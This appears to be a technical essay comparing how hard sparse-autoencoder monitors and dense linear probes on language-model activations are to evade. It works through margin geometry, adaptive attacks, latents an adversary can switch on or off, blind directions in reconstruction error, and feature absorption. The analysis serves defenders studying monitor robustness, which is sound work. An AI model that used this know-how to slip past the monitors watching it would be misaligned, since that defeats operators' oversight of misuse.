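# Sparse-feature monitors and dense linear probes: which is harder to evade?

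## What the monitors read and what counts as evasion

An activation monitor is a small classifier that reads the numbers a language model computes internally and estimates whether the model is dealing with something its operator wants to catch, such as a request for help with a cyberattack. Such monitors add little computation because the model already produces those numbers when it answers, so only the classifier is extra. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes monitors for cyber misuse at Google DeepMind. Its findings informed the monitors that Google has since put into public versions of Gemini, its main language model.

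Some monitors read the model's activations directly. Others first pass them through a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses them as a short list of active features, many of which people can name. Named features make it easier to see why a monitor raised an alarm, but the conversion loses information and may also give an adversary another target. Which kind of monitor is harder to evade depends on what each one computes and how evasion is defined.

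### From text to flag

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model represents every token as a vector, often several thousand numbers long, called the token's activation and written h below. A text of 200 tokens yields 200 activations per layer. Kramár and colleagues use the activations from a single layer in the middle of the model.

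The monitor scores each token's activation, pools these scores into one score for the text, and flags the text if the pooled score exceeds a threshold τ. The operator can then block the answer or look more closely. Training the classifier does not determine τ, so Kramár and colleagues choose it on separate data by minimising a weighted sum of errors, in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack.

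What a monitor measures also depends on which tokens it scores. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) compared two positions in 15 models. At the last token of the user's request, the activation mostly reflects the request, while at the last token before the reply begins, it tracks whether the model is about to comply or refuse.

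The simplest monitor is the dense linear probe:

s(h) = w·h + b

The linear probe is dense because it gives every coordinate of the activation vector h a weight. Logistic regression on labelled examples finds the weight vector w and the bias b. The vector w defines a direction in activation space, and the score measures how far h lies along it.

A nonlinear probe has at least one hidden layer between activation and score. Mishra and colleagues use one layer of ReLU units, which keep positive values and set negative ones to zero. Such a probe can respond to combinations of coordinates that no single direction captures. Linear and nonlinear probes usually pool by a fixed rule, such as taking the mean or maximum over tokens. An attention probe also learns how to pool. It computes a weight for each token from that token's activation, so a few informative tokens can dominate the score of a long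 text.

### The sparse code

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) consists of an encoder and a decoder:

z = f(W_enc h + b_enc)
ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The encoder turns the activation h into a much longer vector z, whose entries are the latents. The decoder rebuilds an approximation ĥ of h from the latents. For any given token, most latents are zero, and the nonzero ones form the active set. In *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) trained an SAE with about 512,000 latents on activations of OpenAI's GPT-4o. Of these latents, 64 were active per token, or roughly one in 8,000.

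The function f produces the zeros, and it comes in three common forms. Suppose W_enc h + b_enc gives four latents the values 0.2, 1.5, −0.4 and 0.9.

- ReLU sets negative values to zero, which leaves 0.2, 1.5, 0 and 0.9.
- JumpReLU sets everything below a positive threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. With a threshold of 1 for every latent, only 1.5 remains.
- TopK keeps the k largest values. With k = 2 these are 1.5 and 0.9.

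Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, introduced JumpReLU for SAEs because a plain ReLU encoder either lets through weak, spurious values like the 0.2 or shifts everything downwards and understates the latents that really are active. Training minimises the squared distance between h and ĥ and, for ReLU and JumpReLU, adds a penalty for using many latents. TopK needs no penalty because k already fixes the number of active latents. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes a variant that lets this number vary from one input to the next.

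The choice of f matters for a monitor because, under TopK, a latent can drop to zero when others rise, even if its own value before f stays the same. Tillman and Mossing removed this dependence by training with TopK and then switching to JumpReLU for monitoring, with a shared threshold that kept 64 latents active on average.

Latents are named afterwards. Typically, a language model compares texts on which a latent is high with texts on which it is low, and writes a short description of the difference (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026, *Position*). A separate check measures how well the description predicts the latent's values on other texts. The description is a hypothesis about the latent and can be wrong or too narrow.

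An SAE-latent monitor uses SAE latents directly, with no trained classifier on top. A person chooses which latent to monitor. For example, Peng and colleagues reproduce a label from earlier work for a latent about the dangers of bleach and ammonia. An operator worried about household poisons could raise a flag whenever that latent's activation exceeds a threshold.

An SAE probe is a classifier trained on an SAE's latents, z. In the linear case, its score is s = w·z + b. A k-sparse probe uses only k selected latents. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) sets k to 1, 20 or 100 and selects the latents whose firing reveals the most about the label. Tillman and Mossing rank latents by the difference between their average values in the two classes, and found that about 1,000 worked well. A full SAE probe uses every latent. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), a study of lie detection,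 trains the same types of probe both on the raw activations of Google's Gemma-2-27B and on the 131,072 latents of an SAE for that model. SAE probes can also run while the model writes. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* describes linear classifiers on SAE features that estimate, token by token, whether a model is exploiting the measure used to score it.

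A linear SAE probe is linear in z but not in h, because z = f(h) and f is nonlinear. With a ReLU SAE, the full mapping from h to the score has the same form as a nonlinear probe with one very wide hidden layer. However, the hidden layer of an ordinary nonlinear probe learns from labelled examples of harm, while an SAE's encoder learns only to reconstruct activations, usually without labels.

### Evasion as two conditions

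An attack evades a monitor only if the model still shows the behaviour being monitored and the score stays below the threshold in the same case. A prompt that gets past the monitor but draws a refusal is useless to an adversary who wants help with an intrusion. *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking* (Aremu, Ognev and colleagues, 2026) counts an attack on a chat service as successful when the response is harmful and unflagged. Its evasion rate is the share of harmful responses that the monitor misses.

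Measured evasion depends on the denominator. Suppose 100 attack prompts produce 20 harmful answers and the monitor misses 15 of them. The evasion rate among harmful answers is 75%, but the attacker succeeded in only 15% of attempts. Either figure is fair to report, but comparing two monitors requires using the same figure for both.

Researchers also have to check that the behaviour survived the attempt to evade the monitor. Kramár and colleagues had a language model rewrite attack prompts as stories. Because a rewrite can make a harmful request harmless without anyone noticing, they used an automatic grader to confirm that the answers were still harmful. This check matters as much, perhaps more, when researchers alter the activation directly. A large enough change to the vector will lower almost any score, but the model may no longer produce the behaviour the monitor was meant to detect.

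How the two conditions relate depends on what the score tracks. If it tracks something the behaviour depends on, lowering the score spoils the behaviour, which helps the defender. Mishra and colleagues describe a case that is worse for the defender. A score taken just before the reply follows the model's own tendency to refuse, so a persuasive framing that makes refusal less likely also lowers the score, helping the adversary meet both conditions at once.

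### Four tests that pass for one

Researchers use the word "robust" for results from four rather different tests.

The mildest test is accuracy on familiar data. Tillman and Mossing, for example, train a probe on 80% of a labelled set and test it on the remaining 20%. The test examples are new to the probe, but they come from the same source and nobody has tried to disguise them.

Monitors can also fail under distribution shift, when inputs differ from the training data. Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes on short prompts and then tested them on prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens. A mean-pooled linear probe missed 14% of short attacks and 99% of long ones. Mei and Ma (2026), in *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, made milder changes, such as adding an irrelevant sentence or a format wrapper to a request, and measured how the score of a fixed linear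 SAE probe moved relative to its threshold. Such failures show that blind spots exist but give little evidence of how quickly a determined person would find one.

A transferred attack is an input made to defeat one system and then tried on another. Kramár and colleagues apply known jailbreaks to their cyber prompts. These jailbreaks rewrite a prompt so that a model no longer refuses it, and the people who devised them had never seen the probes.

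An adaptive attack is one whose designer knows about the monitor and works against it. Under Aremu and colleagues' strict criterion, the adversary must query some version of the monitor while building the attack and use its score or decision to generate or select the input. An attack that only adjusts to the model's refusals does not meet this criterion. The test set that Kramár and colleagues call "Adaptive Red Teaming" does not meet it either, because Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote each story in a single attempt without seeing any probe score. Kramár and colleagues had tried a more elaborate version with repeated attempts and feedback on success, but dropped it because it did not do significantly better. They also state that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

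Only this last test measures deliberate evasion. NIST (2025), the American standards institute, reports in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that weaker tests have often made defences look stronger than they were. In one case researchers got past ten methods for detecting manipulated inputs, and in another they circumvented 13 published defences with attacks designed for each. Most of this evidence concerns image classifiers, but there is no obvious reason why activation probes should be exempt.

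### What the adversary knows and can change

An adversary who knows nothing about the monitor can only work on the model, without being able to tailor the attack to the monitor. One who knows the method (the layer, the type of probe, the kind of training data) can build a stand-in, attack that, and use the result against the real monitor. This attack is both transferred and adaptive. Aremu and colleagues point out that when a monitor is public and contains no secret or random element, the stand-in is an exact copy and evasion transfers perfectly.

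An adversary who can see scores can use trial and error on the real monitor. NIST distinguishes attackers who see a numerical score from those who see only the final decision, and reports that recent query-based attacks on classifiers typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. An operator can prevent this by recording flags without showing them to the user. An adversary with the most access has the weights and can calculate which change lowers the score fastest. NIST calls this white-box access, and calls minimal knowledge black-box, with a range of gray-box cases between them.

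Researchers have published SAEs for several open models. If an operator builds a sparse monitor on one of these SAEs, the adversary already has access to the encoder, and only the choice of latents, their weights and the threshold remain private. A dense probe has no comparable public component, though anyone with similar labelled data could probably train a reasonable approximation.

An attacker using a chat service can change only the text. Experimenters often alter the activations directly, because continuous vectors are far easier to optimise than words. NIST notes that an attack on a classifier's features may not correspond to any input that someone could supply. A successful attack on activations therefore shows that the monitor has a weak direction, but not that any text can exploit it.

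### Why false positive rates must match

Mishra and colleagues write that "any monitor catches more by flagging more", so an operator can make any monitor hard to evade by lowering its threshold until it flags nearly everything. An invented example has 1,000 harmless texts and 100 attacks, and every attack still draws a harmful answer.

| Monitor and threshold | Harmless texts flagged | False positive rate | Attacks missed |
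|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Dense probe, original threshold | 10 | 1% | 40 |
| SAE probe, original threshold | 100 | 10% | 20 |
| SAE probe, raised threshold | 10 | 1% | 50 |

The SAE probe misses more attacks than the dense probe when its threshold is set for a 1% false positive rate. At the original thresholds, the SAE probe seems twice as hard to evade, but it also wrongly flags ten times as many innocent users.

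The same problem appears in real results. In tests by Kramár and colleagues, a linear probe with a running average over tokens missed 14% of the story rewrites, while the attention-based probe they preferred missed 42%. But the linear probe also flagged 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security, compared with 11% for the attention-based probe. Mishra and colleagues avoid this problem by setting each monitor's threshold so that it flags exactly as many harmless prompts as the model itself refused. At those thresholds, the scores taken just before the reply caught 44% of harmful prompts, while the model itself refused 32%.

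Two monitors matched to the same false-positive rate are matched only on the harmless texts used to set their thresholds. At a single threshold, the mean-pooled linear probe of Kramár and colleagues flagged 1% of ordinary coding prompts and 11% of innocent security questions that resemble attacks. Two monitors with a 1% false-positive rate are comparable if that rate was measured on the same texts and both thresholds stay fixed once the attack begins.

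Even then, other differences can skew a comparison. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, notes that studies of sparse and dense probes differ in their pooling, choice of latents, classifiers and baselines. In one study it discusses, SAE probes with pooling seemed to have an advantage over dense probes, but the advantage shrank when the dense probes could also use attention pooling.

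## How far an activation must move to change each score

Once two monitors have the same false positive rate, they can be compared by their margins. For an activation h that a monitor flags, the margin is the distance from h to the nearest point in activation space that the monitor would not flag. A larger margin means that an adversary has to move the activation further to evade the monitor.

### The margin of a dense linear probe

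It is simplest to fold the threshold τ into the bias, so that the probe flags an activation whenever w·h + b is above zero. Adding a displacement δ to the activation changes the score by w·δ. Among displacements of a given length, the one parallel to w changes the score most, by the length of δ times the length of w. To bring the score to zero, δ must therefore be at least this long:

margin = |w·h + b| / ||w||

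Here ||w|| is the length of w. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, derived the same formula for image classifiers.

Suppose an activation has only two coordinates, with w = (3, 4), b = −5 and h = (5, 5). The score is 30 and w has length 5, so the margin is 6. Moving h by (−3.6, −4.8), a displacement of length 6, puts it on the boundary. Doubling both w and b would double the score to 60 but leave the boundary and margin unchanged, so a high raw score is no evidence that a monitor is hard to push below its threshold.

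The formula covers one token. Under max pooling, an adversary has to move the activation of every token whose score is above the threshold. Under mean pooling, a few tokens can stay above the threshold if the others score low enough to keep the mean below it.

### A single latent is a linear probe

Write e_i for row i of the encoder matrix W_enc. Before the activation function f, latent i has the value e_i·h + b_i, which is a weighted sum of all the coordinates of h plus a bias, just like the score of a dense probe. A ReLU latent is active when this value is above zero. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, point out that the activations on which it fires therefore fill a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary. A JumpReLU latent works the same way with its boundary moved to a positive threshold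 θ_i. When the latent is active, its margin is

(e_i·h + b_i − θ_i) / ||e_i||

with θ_i = 0 for ReLU. If the operator raises the alarm only above some higher value, that value takes the place of θ_i. TopK latents are an exception, because competition between latents gives their firing region a more complicated shape.

An SAE-latent monitor with one ReLU or JumpReLU latent is a linear probe whose direction was learned without labels. The SAE's other latents do not affect its decision. It differs from a dense probe only in where its direction comes from. Logistic regression can choose any direction in activation space, while an operator who picks a latent is limited to the directions the SAE has learned.

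Zhang and colleagues prove that, for a finite set of examples, a single latent can separate a concept from everything else exactly when the smallest convex shape around the concept's examples does not touch the smallest convex shape around all the other examples. The same condition determines whether a dense linear probe can separate them. In the theorem, the encoder row can be chosen freely, but a trained SAE may have no row close to the one required. In a 2025 post from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues describe what looks like such a case. Dense linear probes for detecting harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model, were nearly perfect, while probes on a single latent could not even fit the training data.

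A badly aligned direction reduces the margin indirectly. If harmless texts also activate the latent, the operator has to raise the threshold to limit false alarms, which puts every attack closer to the threshold or already below it.

### An SAE probe is linear in pieces

A linear SAE probe adds up many latents. Write v_i for its weight on latent i. Inactive latents contribute nothing, and each active latent contributes v_i(e_i·h + b_i). As long as the active set stays the same, the score is therefore

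s = u·h + constant, where u is the sum of v_i e_i over the active latents.

An SAE's encoder divides activation space into flat-sided regions, one for each possible set of active features. Within each region, an SAE probe behaves like an ordinary linear probe with direction u, but u changes from one region to the next. *SplInterp* (Budd, Ideami and colleagues, 2025) shows that ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK codes all have this structure, and *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) makes the same observation. Two attacks that look alike to a person can activate different sets of features, so the direction that lowers one attack's score may do little to lower the other's.

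If 64 latents are active, as in the SAE that Tillman and Mossing trained on GPT-4o, u is a combination of at most 64 encoder rows. Moving h orthogonally to all of those rows does not change the score until a latent switches on or off.

Inside one region, the margin formula still holds with u in place of w, but it can fail if the shortest path to a score of zero leaves the region. A ReLU latent falls continuously to zero, so the score changes slope at the boundary without jumping. With JumpReLU, the score jumps by v_i θ_i when latent i rises past its threshold θ_i. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) uses a definition in which each latent has its own threshold.

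Suppose a probe has one active latent, whose encoder row has length 1. The latent's weight is 2, the probe's bias is −1 and the latent's current value is 1.2, so the score is 1.4. If the latent's threshold is 1, an adversary can switch it off with a displacement of 0.2, at which the score drops from 1 to −1. The slope alone would give a margin of 0.7, the displacement that lowers the latent to 0.5 and the score to 0, which is 3.5 times too large.

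Jumps can also help the defender, because a displacement that turns off one latent may push another latent with a positive weight over its threshold, making the score jump back up.

### Can an SAE probe do only what a linear probe can do?

One might argue that SAE probes are at a disadvantage because they can express only a subset of what a linear probe on h can express. The argument relies on the sparse code holding less information than the activation and on the encoder being almost linear.

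A monitor that uses one ReLU or JumpReLU latent is itself a linear probe, but a monitor that combines latents need not be. Suppose the activation is a single number x and the SAE has two ReLU latents, one equal to x when x is positive and the other equal to −x when x is negative. Their sum is the absolute value of x. A probe that flags sums above 1 flags x = 2 and x = −2 but not x = 0. No linear probe on x can do that, because it flags everything on one side of a single point. In a related result, Zhang and colleagues show that rules requiring several latents to fire together can separate a concept from data that surround it on every side, which a single flat boundary cannot do.

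Any information the encoder discards is lost to every classifier trained on z, and a linear probe on h may have been relying on it. But a linear probe can't use all the information in h either. In general, neither family of classifiers contains the other, because the dense probe can use directions that the active latents miss, and the SAE probe can have a nonlinear boundary in h. The family of wide nonlinear probes on h does contain ReLU SAE probes. These facts don't determine which monitor is more accurate or harder to evade, since a nonlinear boundary can bend towards the attacks or away from them.

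### Several latents watching at once

An operator who doesn't want to rely on a single latent can monitor several and raise an alarm if any of them fires. To evade this monitor, a single displacement of the activation must turn off every monitored latent that is firing.

Suppose k latents fire, each with an encoder row of length 1 and a margin of m, and every pair of rows has the same cosine r. (The cosine is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.) The displacement δ must lower all k values by at least m, so e_i·δ ≤ −m for every i. Because the set-up treats all rows alike, the shortest solution moves equally against each of them:

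δ = −a(e_1 + e_2 + … + e_k)

This lowers each latent by a(1 + (k − 1)r), since every row overlaps fully with itself and by r with each of the k − 1 others. Setting that equal to m gives a = m / (1 + (k − 1)r), and the length of δ then comes to

m · √(k / (1 + (k − 1)r))

Suppose a dense probe has a margin of 3 on the same activation and each latent has a margin of 1. These values are assumptions to keep the arithmetic clear, not measurements from a model.

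| Monitor | Cosine between rows | Displacement needed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Dense linear probe | – | 3 |
| One latent | – | 1 |
| Any of 4 latents | 0 | 2 |
| Any of 4 latents | 0.5 | 1.26 |
| Any of 9 latents | 0 | 3 |
| Any of 81 latents | 0.1 | 3 |

Shifting nine orthogonal latents requires moving the activation as far as shifting the dense probe does, although each latent alone requires only a third of that distance. Overlap between the latents quickly reduces this gain. With a pairwise cosine of 0.1, it takes 81 latents to match the dense probe. With a cosine of 0.5, no number of latents is enough, because the required distance never exceeds 1.41 times that for a single latent. Adding latents that respond to nearly the same thing therefore makes evasion only a little harder, since the push that silences one also largely silences the rest.

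The formula also makes the sparse monitor look harder to evade than it is, for two reasons. First, k counts only the watched latents that fire on the attack. If the operator watches nine latents and an attack activates two, the displacement is 1.41, not 3, when the latents' directions are at right angles. Second, each extra latent adds false alarms. If no two of the nine latents misfire on the same harmless text, each must have a false-alarm rate near 0.11% to keep the monitor's rate at 1%. That requires higher thresholds, which reduce m.

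Requiring all k latents to fire before raising the alarm would cut false positives but make the monitor easier to evade. An adversary would need to silence only the easiest latent, so the monitor's margin would be the smallest of the k margins. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found the same geometry in multiclass classifiers, where an image leaves its class by crossing the nearest of several flat boundaries.

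### Does a full SAE probe have a larger attack surface?

A full SAE probe can have more than 100,000 inputs, while a dense probe has a few thousand. An attacker can lower the SAE probe's score by silencing latents with positive weights or raising latents with negative weights. The SAE probe therefore seems to have more places to attack.

Counting inputs is misleading. An adversary cannot set the latents one by one, since they are all functions of the same activation h. A dense probe also has positive and negative weights, and moving h along −w exploits all of them at once. While the set of active latents stays fixed, only the ratio of the score to the length of u matters. That ratio can be larger or smaller than the dense probe's, regardless of the number of latents.

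The argument does apply when latents switch on. An inactive latent contributes nothing to u, so it does not affect the local slope of the score, yet it may sit just below its threshold with a large negative weight. Consider a probe with zero bias and two JumpReLU latents, both with a threshold of 1 and with encoder rows of length 1 at right angles. The first has weight 1 and value 3, so the score is 3. The second has weight −4 and a value before f of 0.9, so it is off. Switching off the first latent takes a displacement of 2. Switching on the second takes barely more than 0.1 and lowers the score by 4, to about −1. A probe with thousands of negative weights may have many such latents near their thresholds. The number within reach of a typical attack has to be measured, because it can't be inferred from the size of the SAE.

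In *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings*, Demontis, Russu and colleagues (2017) trained linear spam filters on 200 word features from emails and linear malware filters on 114 keyword counts from PDF files. They then let an attacker with full knowledge of the classifier change a growing number of features. The most robust classifier had been trained to keep its largest weight small, which spreads the weight evenly and forces the attacker to change many features. Classifiers that put their weight on a few features have less of that protection.

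This is a warning for a k-sparse SAE probe if an adversary can silence chosen latents individually and the attack is measured by how many it silences. If the attack is measured by the ordinary distance that h moves, evenness matters much less. *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness* (2018) found that, by that measure, linear handwritten-digit classifiers with few non-zero weights were about as robust as dense ones, or slightly less robust.

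### Non-negative weights

An operator can close the second route by forbidding negative weights. ReLU and JumpReLU latents are never negative, so with v_i ≥ 0 an extra active latent can only raise the score or leave it unchanged. In the example above, this removes the shorter escape, and the adversary again needs a displacement of 2. An any-of-k monitor already has this property. The restriction doesn't give a dense probe comparable protection, because the coordinates of h can be positive or negative.

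Malware researchers have tried the idea on their detectors. An attacker can easily add harmless-looking content to a malicious program but cannot easily remove the parts that make it work. Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, compared detectors with and without negative weights against an attacker who knew the model completely but could only add material. One detector, MalConv, is a neural network that classifies Windows programs from their raw bytes. Another uses short byte sequences, and two more are spam filters trained on emails from 2006 and 2007.

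| Detector | Evasion, ordinary weights | Evasion, non-negative weights | Accuracy without attack, ordinary | Accuracy without attack, non-negative |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MalConv | 95.4% | 0.6% | 94.1% | 89.4% |
| Byte sequences | 100% | 0% | 95.5% | 91.1% |
| Spam, 2006 | 100% | 0% | 96.5% | 82.6% |
| Spam, 2007 | 100% | 0% | 99.7% | 93.6% |

Seven added words were enough to get every message past the ordinary 2006 spam filter, and four were enough in 2007. Restricting the filters to non-negative weights stopped this completely, but it made them markedly less accurate on normal mail because they could no longer count evidence that a message was legitimate. Kouzemtchenko (2018), in *Defending Malware Classification Networks Against Adversarial Perturbations with Non-Negative Weight Restrictions*, started with the same strict constraint and then loosened it to regain accuracy.

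Banning negative weights would also make an SAE probe less accurate. For example, a negative weight on a latent for safety instructions may be what keeps the probe from flagging a warning label. Without that weight, the operator has to accept more false alarms or raise the threshold, and a higher threshold reduces the margin that the ban was supposed to protect.

The 0.6% that still evaded MalConv did so because the network had learned to treat the padding at the end of short files as slightly suspicious. Appending a section replaced some of that padding, so an attacker could remove a feature just by adding bytes. According to *Mal2GCN* (2021), later studies found the non-negative version of MalConv still vulnerable to appended content.

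Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025) show in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* that a monotonic detector, whose score never falls when a feature rises, is safe only if the attacker's edits can never lower a feature. Many common features break this condition. For instance, the share of a file made up of a given byte falls when someone adds other bytes. On a standard set of several thousand features, a monotonic network withstood all eight attacks in 71.5% of cases, compared with 82.0% for an unconstrained network. Adding a trained linear layer in front of the monotonic network, which combined or dropped the features that edits could lower, raised its rate to 96.0%.

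SAE latents are probably fragile features, because adding words to a prompt can lower latents as well as add them. A language model computes each activation from the token and its context, and most chat models process text from left to right, so a sentence placed before a request can lower latents on every token that follows. Words appended after the request cannot change the activations of earlier tokens, but they can dilute a mean-pooled score. They cannot change a max-pooled score over those earlier tokens, whether the probe is sparse or dense and whether or not it has negative weights. Non-negative weights therefore make an SAE probe monotonic in its latents, but not in the text that an adversary writes.

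### Why the distances are only lower bounds

The margin is the shortest conceivable displacement that would evade the monitor. A real attack has to work through text and preserve the behaviour, which rules out many displacements, so it needs one at least as long as the margin and possibly much longer.

The margin is the minimum distance an activation must move, but even a much larger move need not be hard to produce. Changing a single word can move an activation by many times the margin. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (Li, Srinivas and colleagues, 2025) measures perturbations by the number of tokens edited, because adversaries can alter a prompt far more easily than an activation. Gimenez and colleagues make the parallel point about malware, whose author does not care how much of a file changes as long as the program still works.

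Distances also need a scale. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues divided each displacement by the length of the input. By that measure, changes averaging about 0.2% were enough to fool GoogLeNet, an image classifier of the time, while a small network for handwritten digits needed about 20%. Two monitors on the same layer can share this scale, but activations vary more in some directions than in others. Suppose the dense probe's margin is 3 in a direction where ordinary texts have a standard deviation of 3, and the latent's margin is 1 in a direction where the standard deviation is 0.2. The activation is then one standard deviation from the dense probe's boundary and five from the latent's. A rewording that shifts the activation by a typical amount would be more likely to cross the dense probe's boundary, even though that probe's margin is three times as large.

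The margin formula also gives the same number whether the model needs the information along w to carry out a harmful request or w only picks up a correlate of harm, which an adversary can remove without making the model any less able to carry out the request.

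## What the sparse code leaves out

Every activation h is the sum of the SAE's reconstruction ĥ and a reconstruction error, written ε below:

h = ĥ + ε

The score of a dense linear probe splits in the same way. Write d_i for column i of the decoder matrix W_dec, which is the direction that latent i adds to the reconstruction. Then

w·h + b = Σ z_i (w·d_i) + w·ε + constant

A linear SAE probe can reproduce the sum over latents by giving latent i the weight w·d_i, but it cannot include the error term w·ε. Suppose an attack scores 5 on the dense probe, with 2 coming from the latents and 3 from the error. If both monitors have a threshold of 4, the dense probe flags the attack and an SAE probe with those weights misses it. An SAE probe that learns its own weights may recover part of the difference, because some latents correlate with the error.

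A monitor that reads only latents gives two activations the same score if their latents match, no matter how much their reconstruction errors differ. Activations in Gemma 2 9B have 3,584 dimensions, so when 64 latents are active, there are at least 3,520 independent directions in which a small change to the activation affects only the error.

### Lost information and evasion

Any classifier on z can be turned into a classifier on h by running the encoder first, so the best possible classifier on h is at least as accurate as the best possible one on z. But we can't infer from this which of two probes trained on limited data is more accurate, or which is harder to evade. A dense linear probe also misses some changes to h. In Gemma 2 9B, moving h in any of the 3,583 independent directions perpendicular to w leaves the probe's score unchanged.

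An adversary can exploit a blind direction only if text can move the activation along it while the model keeps up the behaviour. Losing information can also make a monitor harder to evade. Suppose the attacks in the training data happen to be in formal English. A dense probe may learn to treat formality as evidence of an attack, and an adversary can then lower the score by writing casually. If the SAE has no latent for formality, a probe on its latents is less likely to learn this. But if the SAE drops the difference between asking how to stop an intrusion and asking how to carry one out, no classifier on the latents can recover it.

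### What the error contains

In 2024, *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* examined the errors of published SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B on about 247,000 activations from ordinary text. A linear map from the activation h predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance of the error vector, depending on the SAE, which would not be possible if the error were structureless noise. A linear probe predicted 70% to 95% of the variance in the error's squared length.

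The linearly predictable part probably includes features that the SAE has not learned, and it shrinks as dictionaries grow. In the middle layers, the nonlinear part stayed roughly constant as the number of latents rose, provided the number of active latents stayed the same. A new SAE trained on the nonlinear part reconstructed it poorly and produced latents that were harder to interpret.

The language model uses at least some of what is missing. Removing either part of the error from the activation made the model predict text worse, roughly in proportion to the size of the part removed. Gurnee reported in 2024 that replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction harmed the model's predictions more than a random change of the same length. Two follow-ups that year, by Heimersheim and Mendel and by Lee and Heimersheim, found that this excess disappeared with a fairer comparison, in which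 the random change pointed from one real activation towards another. SAE errors are thus not unusually harmful for their size. None of these results shows that the error contains evidence of misuse. To establish that, someone would have to train one probe on ε and another on z for the same behaviour.

### When a small reported error is misleading

SAE developers usually report the share of variance that the reconstruction explains. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* found that this figure can hide a large loss. In many language models, a few coordinates take enormous values at a few token positions. These massive activations can put 70% to 99.9% of the variance in a middle layer along a single direction, the first principal component. An SAE that reconstructs this direction well gets a high score even if it reconstructs the other directions poorly.

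If p is the share of variance along the dominant direction, and the SAE rebuilds that direction almost perfectly, then

unexplained share elsewhere ≈ reported unexplained share / (1 − p)

When the dominant direction holds 99% of the variance (p = 0.99), a reported loss of 0.2% means a loss of 20% outside that direction. For Qwen-2.5-7B, SAEs that explained 99.96% of the total variance left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. The gap between the two losses varies across published SAEs. In the first Gemma Scope collection (Google's SAEs for Gemma 2), the loss outside the dominant direction was only 1.02 to 1.05 times the reported loss, while in Gemma Scope 2 it was typically about twice the reported loss.

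Massive activations also leave few latents to represent the content of the text. On tokens with these activations, TopK SAEs for three models used about 63 of their 64 active latents for the dominant direction. In GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, those tokens are mostly the first in a text, so a monitor applied to later tokens loses little, but in Qwen-2.5-7B the direction still dominates after the first token.

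An operator who picks latents by their effect on the model is also likely to get latents that are specific to one SAE training run. In five models, 43 to 48 of the 50 most influential latents had no counterpart in a second SAE trained from a different random start, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 latents chosen at random. Excluding the few latents aligned with the dominant direction largely fixed this.

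On four text-classification tasks and eight models, probes on 20 SAE latents were 5 to 7 percentage points less accurate than dense probes on the full activation. Removing the dominant direction before training the SAE changed the sparse probes' average accuracy by less than one point. Massive activations therefore explain little of this gap, although they distort the reported reconstruction quality and the ranking of latents.

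### Concepts that split or disappear into other latents

A latent can also stay at zero when the concept in its label is present. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) describes two ways this happens, drawing on Chanin and colleagues (2024). In feature splitting, several narrow latents divide up a concept that one latent was expected to cover. In feature absorption, a narrow latent, often tied to a particular word, takes over part of a broader latent's direction, so the broader latent fails to fire in some contexts where it should.

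Absorption arises because SAE training penalises or limits the number of active latents. Suppose a model represents a text about grenades using a general direction g for weapons and a specific direction s for grenades. An SAE with one latent for each direction must activate both. If the decoder direction of the grenade latent becomes g + s, that latent alone can reconstruct the same vector and the weapons latent can stay at zero, so training favours this change. The weapons latent then fires on rifles and knives but not on grenades, although "weapons" still describes everything it fires on.

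An adversary could accidentally evade an SAE-latent monitor on that latent by using a more specific word. The sparse code still contains the information, so a full SAE probe can use it if the training examples include grenades. An operator can also monitor the narrow latents, but this produces more false alarms.

Some concepts may have no latent. O'Neill and colleagues cite a 2024 example in which Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but an SAE with 34 million latents had features for only about 60% of the boroughs.

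### Competition for a fixed budget

The latents of a TopK SAE compete to be among the k that stay active. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how often a latent that is active on a text stays active on a paraphrase. They trained SAEs on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, with three dictionary sizes and three values of k. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and people checked that they preserved the meaning.

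For rare latents, meaning those active on 0.5% to 5% of activations, k mattered much more than dictionary size.

| Active latents allowed (k) | Rare latents that stayed active | Texts with a near-tie at the cutoff |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 32 | 64.5% | 10% |
| 64 | 59.1% | 27% |
| 128 | 49.7% | 54% |

The middle column averages over the three dictionary sizes. Increasing the dictionary size from 3,072 to 12,288 latents changed the corresponding average by less than two points. Reconstruction improved as k grew, so an operator who chose the SAE with the lowest reconstruction error would have chosen the one with the least reliable rare latents.

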